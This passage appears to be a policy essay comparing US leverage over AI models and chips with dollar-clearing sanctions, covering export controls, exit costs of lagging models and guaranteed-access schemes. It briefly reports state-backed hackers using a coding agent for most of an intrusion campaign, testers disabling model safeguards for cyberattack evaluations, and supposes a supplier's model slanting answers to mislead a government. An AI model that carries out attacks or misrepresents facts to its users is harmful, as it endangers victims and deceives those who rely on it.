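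The projects also give their owners different amounts of independence. A European government that already has its chips can run whatever model it likes on them. The Gulf projects need American licences to grow, and an American company will help run the one in Abu Dhabi. The hospitals could manage with a small part of JUPITER or a few servers on site. A country that wanted to train a model as good as the best American ones would need far more chips and have to buy most of them from American companies.

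## Would control of AI be the same kind of power?

A country needs American chips to train a leading AI model, much as a bank needs an account in New York to clear dollars. Some authors draw this comparison to recommend American control of AI, and others to warn against it.

### Authors who compare AI with the dollar

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the whole world, including China, to build on American technology just as it builds on the dollar, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia’s Huang Says U.S. Tech Stack Should Be Global Standard* (2025). Nvidia was trying to resume chip sales to China at the time.

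In a CSIS commentary, Girishankar proposes tying chip licences to settlement in dollars, but concedes that computing is harder to police than oil. A tanker unloads at a port, while a diagnostic model trained in Abu Dhabi can serve a hospital in Berlin through servers on three continents. He would therefore make buyers pay in dollar-backed stablecoins, digital tokens that leave a record of each transaction. Jensen's CSIS proposal includes extra AI capacity for allies when they need it, rather like a Federal Reserve swap line. Washington would presumably choose which allies received it.

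Economists at AMRO think AI might one day tie buyers to a currency, as oil tied them to the dollar, but they don't predict that it will.

One critic, the writer Evgeny Morozov, describes American offers of "sovereign AI" to other countries as the last act of a play that began with dollar diplomacy and continued with oil diplomacy, according to bedwards in *The AI Bubble in 2026 (1/4)*. Rohozinski, in *Sovereignty by Download*, argues that chip controls and dollar sanctions both drive users away, since each new chip control strengthens the case for Chinese models and each new sanctions listing strengthens the case for settling payments in stablecoins. His evidence from stablecoins is weaker than it looks, because most of them track the dollar. A trader in Lagos who uses them avoids American banks but still depends on the dollar. Girishankar wants to use the same stablecoins to strengthen the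 dollar.

Others doubt that anyone can control AI as tightly as the United States controls dollar clearing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that people will get around any single point of control, citing the grey market in chips. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, argues that most countries can get AI that is good enough without building a leading model.

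### The tests side by side

| Test | Dollar payments | AI infrastructure | Which is more dominating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance of power | The United States hosts the final step of most dollar payments | American companies lead, but depend on chips made in Taiwan | The dollar |
| Exit cost | Very high for anyone who needs an international bank | Low for routine work, possibly very high for defence and research | The dollar now, AI if progress is fast |
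| Checks | Published rules, petitions and limited review by courts | Private letters, with no published criteria or set appeal | AI |
| Visibility | Officials can obtain names and amounts | Suppliers may hold the full content of users' requests | AI, unless the user runs the model locally |
| Who holds the lever | The US government, with banks carrying out its orders | The US government and several companies, each able to act alone | AI, unless companies compete to serve the user |

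The last column is a judgment about the present, and several of the entries could change within a few years.

### Where the two powers are alike

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies Farrell and Newman's theory of chokepoints to AI. In its account, the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them, rather than a network, but a government with authority over the hub can still shut people out. The paper cites a finding by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the leading models.

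The American position is less one-sided in AI than in finance, where the Federal Reserve needs no foreign supplier to settle a payment. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against the word "supremacy" because American companies rely heavily on Asia to manufacture and package their chips.

In both systems, companies also refuse more customers than the law requires. Okhodjaev writes in *The Access List*, a newsletter about Central Asia, that OpenAI serves only countries on its published list. The list leaves out Russia and Belarus, although American sanctions do not ban all dealings with either. Okhodjaev compares the risk of Central Asia losing access to AI with the experience of the region's banks, which have been under suspicion for a decade largely because of a neighbouring country's status. The comparison is reasonable,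 though okhodjaev offers it only as an analogy and knows of no plan to cut the region off.

Control of AI could allow more surveillance than control of payments. A payment message contains names and an amount, whereas a finance ministry's requests to a model might contain its draft budget. Rohozinski points out that an American law, the CLOUD Act, lets Washington demand data from American companies wherever they store it. For okhodjaev, a bank that sends customers' records to a foreign model is therefore exposed every day, not only when someone cuts off its access.

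But the United States has built fewer systems for monitoring AI than for monitoring payments. American banks must keep records of even fairly small transfers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who might be training powerful models, but okhodjaev found no final rule.

Finally, both powers give other countries a reason to hedge. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, used language models to analyse what companies told investors about sanctions, tariffs and export controls, and found that Chinese companies responded to American chip controls by doing more research at home. The economists expect AI to create dependence in the same way payment systems do, because large suppliers have lower costs and local alternatives never grow.

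Woodward and Rogoyski find a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and even after that could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite being allied with the United States for decades. According to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), former Commerce Department official Saif Khan predicted after the June 2026 cut-off that much of the world would come to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least "on the margin".

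### A model can be stored, but clearing cannot

The best reason to think that control of AI would be less dominating than control of the dollar is that a model is a file that users can keep. Once the Portuguese hospitals have downloaded one, they need nobody's consent to run it next week. A payment is a change in another bank's books, and that bank has to agree to it every time. Even a bank with a store of gold or banknotes still needs a New York bank to agree to process tomorrow's transfer.

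CEPA, a Washington think tank, goes further, arguing that no country can suddenly ban the use of an open model. That is true of the copies, but a government can threaten the people who use them. Woodward and Rogoyski cite July 2026 reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Okhodjaev adds that a Central Asian bank already worried about secondary sanctions would have to treat a Chinese model as a compliance risk. Washington could therefore use the dollar to keep foreign users from switching from American AI to Chinese models. A bank that ran one could lose its New York account, and with it access to dollars, even though it would still have the model.

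The stored copy also has to be good enough. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 chips. That is eight times as many as in the single server that can hold DeepSeek-V3, but a national health service could still afford them.

British and American government testers measured how well K3 could attack a simulated company network. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference.

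### Does the leader need its users?

Driving foreign users away from the dollar would make it less useful to Americans too, which gives Washington a weak reason to hold back on sanctions. *Weaponized Plumbing* (Pelc, 2023) describes this kind of power as shrinking as soon as its owner uses it.

An AI leader may not have even this restraint. A model that designs drugs for an American company works just as well if nobody in Portugal uses it. Foreign customers matter mainly because they pay. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (June 2026) noted that wary customers could limit the revenue growth of OpenAI and Anthropic just before both planned to go public. But Axios added that Anthropic was subsidising its most expensive models, so switching them off saved it money in the short run.

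Chips are scarce, and a leader might eventually have better uses for them than serving foreigners. Suppose an hour on a chip earns 3 dollars from a foreign hospital but produces 10 dollars' worth of research at home. The leader would then lose nothing by cutting off the hospital, and might even gain. No government has been in this position with a currency, because printing another dollar does not require taking one from a domestic user.

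Foreign suppliers can restrain the United States more effectively than foreign customers can, because it needs TSMC's factories in Taiwan and the chipmaking machines of ASML, a Dutch company. Similarly, the financial system that gives the United States leverage over China also limits how it can use that leverage, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). With AI, the Netherlands could retaliate, but Portugal, which has no comparable supplier, would mostly depend on the Netherlands to do so on its behalf.

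### What AI could do to a state

Sanctions mostly remove options or attach penalties to them. AI could also change how a government sees its options. Suppose officials in Ankara ask an American model how exposed Turkish banks are to US sanctions, and the answer overstates the danger. The officials might restrain their banks without any threat from Washington. Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so a supplier that could do this at will would dominate the government even if it never did so.

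Rohozinski thinks a government that relies on an American model for this question has already given up part of its statecraft, though he gives no example of a supplier slanting its model's answers. Asking several models from different countries would help catch crude bias. The Asset's *Access not ownership key to AI sovereignty outside US* recommends being able to switch between models because this weakens a threat to withdraw any one of them. But downloading a model does not solve the problem of bias. Okhodjaev points out that users cannot independently establish what a Chinese developer trained its model to favour, and that no loss of access ever reveals this kind of dependence.

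AI can also act against people who are not its customers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, although only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The case is evidence against assuming that the leader controls what its AI does, since hackers backed by a rival state used an American company's product.

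This difference could make AI control much worse than dollar control. Sanctions hurt a country by excluding it from something, so it can protect itself by finding a substitute. Giving up American AI would not protect it from an American cyberattack. Lovett's test is hard to apply to such an attack, because the victim need not depend on a continuing relationship with the attacker. Pettit's test is easy to apply, since a state that could break into another's power stations at will, without any effective check, would dominate it.

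Competition is harder to classify. If AI lets American shipyards underbid Korean ones, the Korean yards lose business, but nobody has interfered with their choices. Losing customers to a better competitor is not domination. It can lead to domination, though, if the losing country comes to depend on the winner for things it used to make, or needs the winner's permission to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that a nation's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. If so, officials who grant chip licences would be deciding how far other countries' economies could grow.

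### Government and companies

OFAC writes the rules for sanctions, and banks carry them out, often too zealously. AI companies have more discretion than banks, because they decide what a model will refuse to do, whether to release it and where to sell it. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that the companies themselves could cut off weaker states in a dispute.

Competition between companies protects customers to some extent, since a hospital that Anthropic turns away can try Google. It protects them much less when the US government has made the same request of every company. Freezing Russia's reserves required two parties to agree, whereas either the company or the government could cut off an AI customer largely on its own.

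It can also be hard for a company denied access to a model to tell whether the developer or the government made the decision, and so whom to ask. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June 2026, only about 20 organisations had access at first, and an internal memo described the government as approving customers one by one. After the general release on 9 July, a White House spokesperson said that the government had given no approval and that companies needed none. Okhodjaev, who recounts this, concludes that the process worked much like a licence but had no published criteria and no appeal.

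The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was little better. The Commerce Department had not published its letter when Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* examined the order, so outsiders had to rely on second-hand accounts of its scope and reasons. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, objects that a narrow group is deciding, on terms nobody else can see, who may use these models. OFAC at least publishes its lists. As okhodjaev notes, people can argue with a published rule even if it is unfair. Portugal could object to its place in the Biden administration's middle tier, but objecting to an unwritten rule would be much harder.

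*The Anthropic episode*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, disputes the popular description of the June order as a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. It argues that export control law was the only tool immediately available, and that this law happens to apply to foreigners. This is probably right, and it is a reason not to expect frequent cut-offs. But the order is no less arbitrary in Pettit's sense, because Europeans could not have stopped it if the motive had been hostile.

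### What a six-month lag costs

Exit cost depends on how good the best alternative is, and for AI that alternative is usually a model some months behind. Suppose the newest American models would be worth 10 billion dollars to a country over the coming year. The best model it could use without American permission is six months behind, and switching to it would cost 1 billion dollars.

If the value of the newest models grows by a factor of g each year, a model six months behind provides less by the share

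1 − g^(−1/2)

With slow progress, say g = 1.21, the country loses about 9 percent of the value, or 0.9 billion dollars. The cost of switching raises its exit cost to 1.9 billion. With fast progress, say g = 4, it loses half the value, and its exit cost is 6 billion.

Now suppose Washington demands that the country remove Chinese equipment from its ports, which would cost $3 billion. The country should refuse if progress is slow and comply if it is fast, even though the lag is six months in both cases.

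The growth in AI's value to the user matters here, and it may differ greatly from progress on benchmarks. A model that already writes good discharge letters cannot write them four times better. The same models could therefore bring slow progress for the hospitals and fast progress for their country's cyber defence agency. According to heise online's *Europe can and must break free from AI dependencies*, many security teams lost almost nothing when Fable 5 disappeared, because the model's safeguards already blocked much of their work or passed it to a weaker model.

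The lag is uncertain. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months. With a two-month lag, the country would lose only about a fifth of the value even if progress were fast. But the true lag may be longer than the gap between published models, because American companies keep stronger models to themselves.

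Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, argues that tighter controls could lock in an American lead over China of 12 to 24 months. With a lead of that size and fast progress, a country using the older models would lose between 75 and 94 percent of the value. The controls target China, but every country whose main alternative to American AI is a Chinese model would also lose more by giving up American AI.

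A lead could also grow by itself if the leader used its best model to build the next one. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, a forum post, cites one estimate that Mythos made Anthropic's research 1.55 times as fast, while employees informally guessed about four times. If the lower figure held for the leader's whole industry and followers got no such help, a six-month lag would grow to almost 13 months after a year, measured at the followers' pace. This is an extreme case because followers have capable models too. The measured gap between the United States and China has been shrinking so far, which is evidence against a runaway lead but does not rule one out.

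Dollar clearing doesn't have this uncertainty. A bank that loses access cannot fall back on a version that is six months behind, so the loss is ruinous whether technology moves quickly or slowly. AI control is therefore less dominating than dollar control if progress is slow, but could be considerably more dominating if it is fast.

### Guaranteed access

Woodward and Rogoyski want governments that depend on foreign models to negotiate for access as they do for energy supplies. The agreement would state when the supplier may restrict a model, require consultation first, exempt allies and provide remedies. Some governments have already tried to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*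 argues that European leaders could have sought guaranteed early access to highly capable models. The EU got Mythos about two months after Anthropic began sharing it. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn’t try to build its own frontier AI* recommends that Australia try to influence how Washington shares models with allies.

A guarantee against cut-offs would be hard to enforce. The United States could withdraw from an agreement on AI, as it did from its friendship treaty with Iran. Suppliers could deposit money abroad that customers would receive automatically after a cut-off, but the money would not restore a hospital's access to its model. A guarantee would also do little about models that a company never releases.

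### Shared governance

Allies could instead insist that Washington get their agreement before cutting anyone off. The Netherlands and Taiwan have something to bargain with, as Belgium did with the Russian money at Euroclear. A board of governments that could veto a cut-off would be a much stronger check than anything that now limits OFAC.

But governments without a seat would be no safer, and they might face a more united group of suppliers. A veto could also delay the response to a model that really was dangerous. One compromise is to let the United States unilaterally suspend a model for two weeks and require a vote after that. The controls of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so the vote would have come when they were nearly over.

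### Local copies

Storing a model in the country that uses it gives the strongest protection, because no later decision in Washington can undo it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for running models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, and small countries could share one. American companies could go further and place copies of their closed models in data centres that other governments control. No reform of the dollar could offer this protection, because New York banks would not honour a copy of the clearing system kept elsewhere.

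The developer of a model whose copies cannot be withdrawn would have no way to switch it off everywhere if testers discovered that it could help someone build a weapon. A thief who stole the weights could also strip out the safeguards. Companies would therefore probably agree to share only models they considered fairly harmless.

The copy would also lose value as newer models came out. In the example with fast progress, it would be worth half as much as the newest model after six months and a quarter as much after a year. A country relying on the copy would need a steady supply of new models, so it would again depend on a guarantee of access. With fast progress, the leader would also gain more by threatening to break that guarantee.
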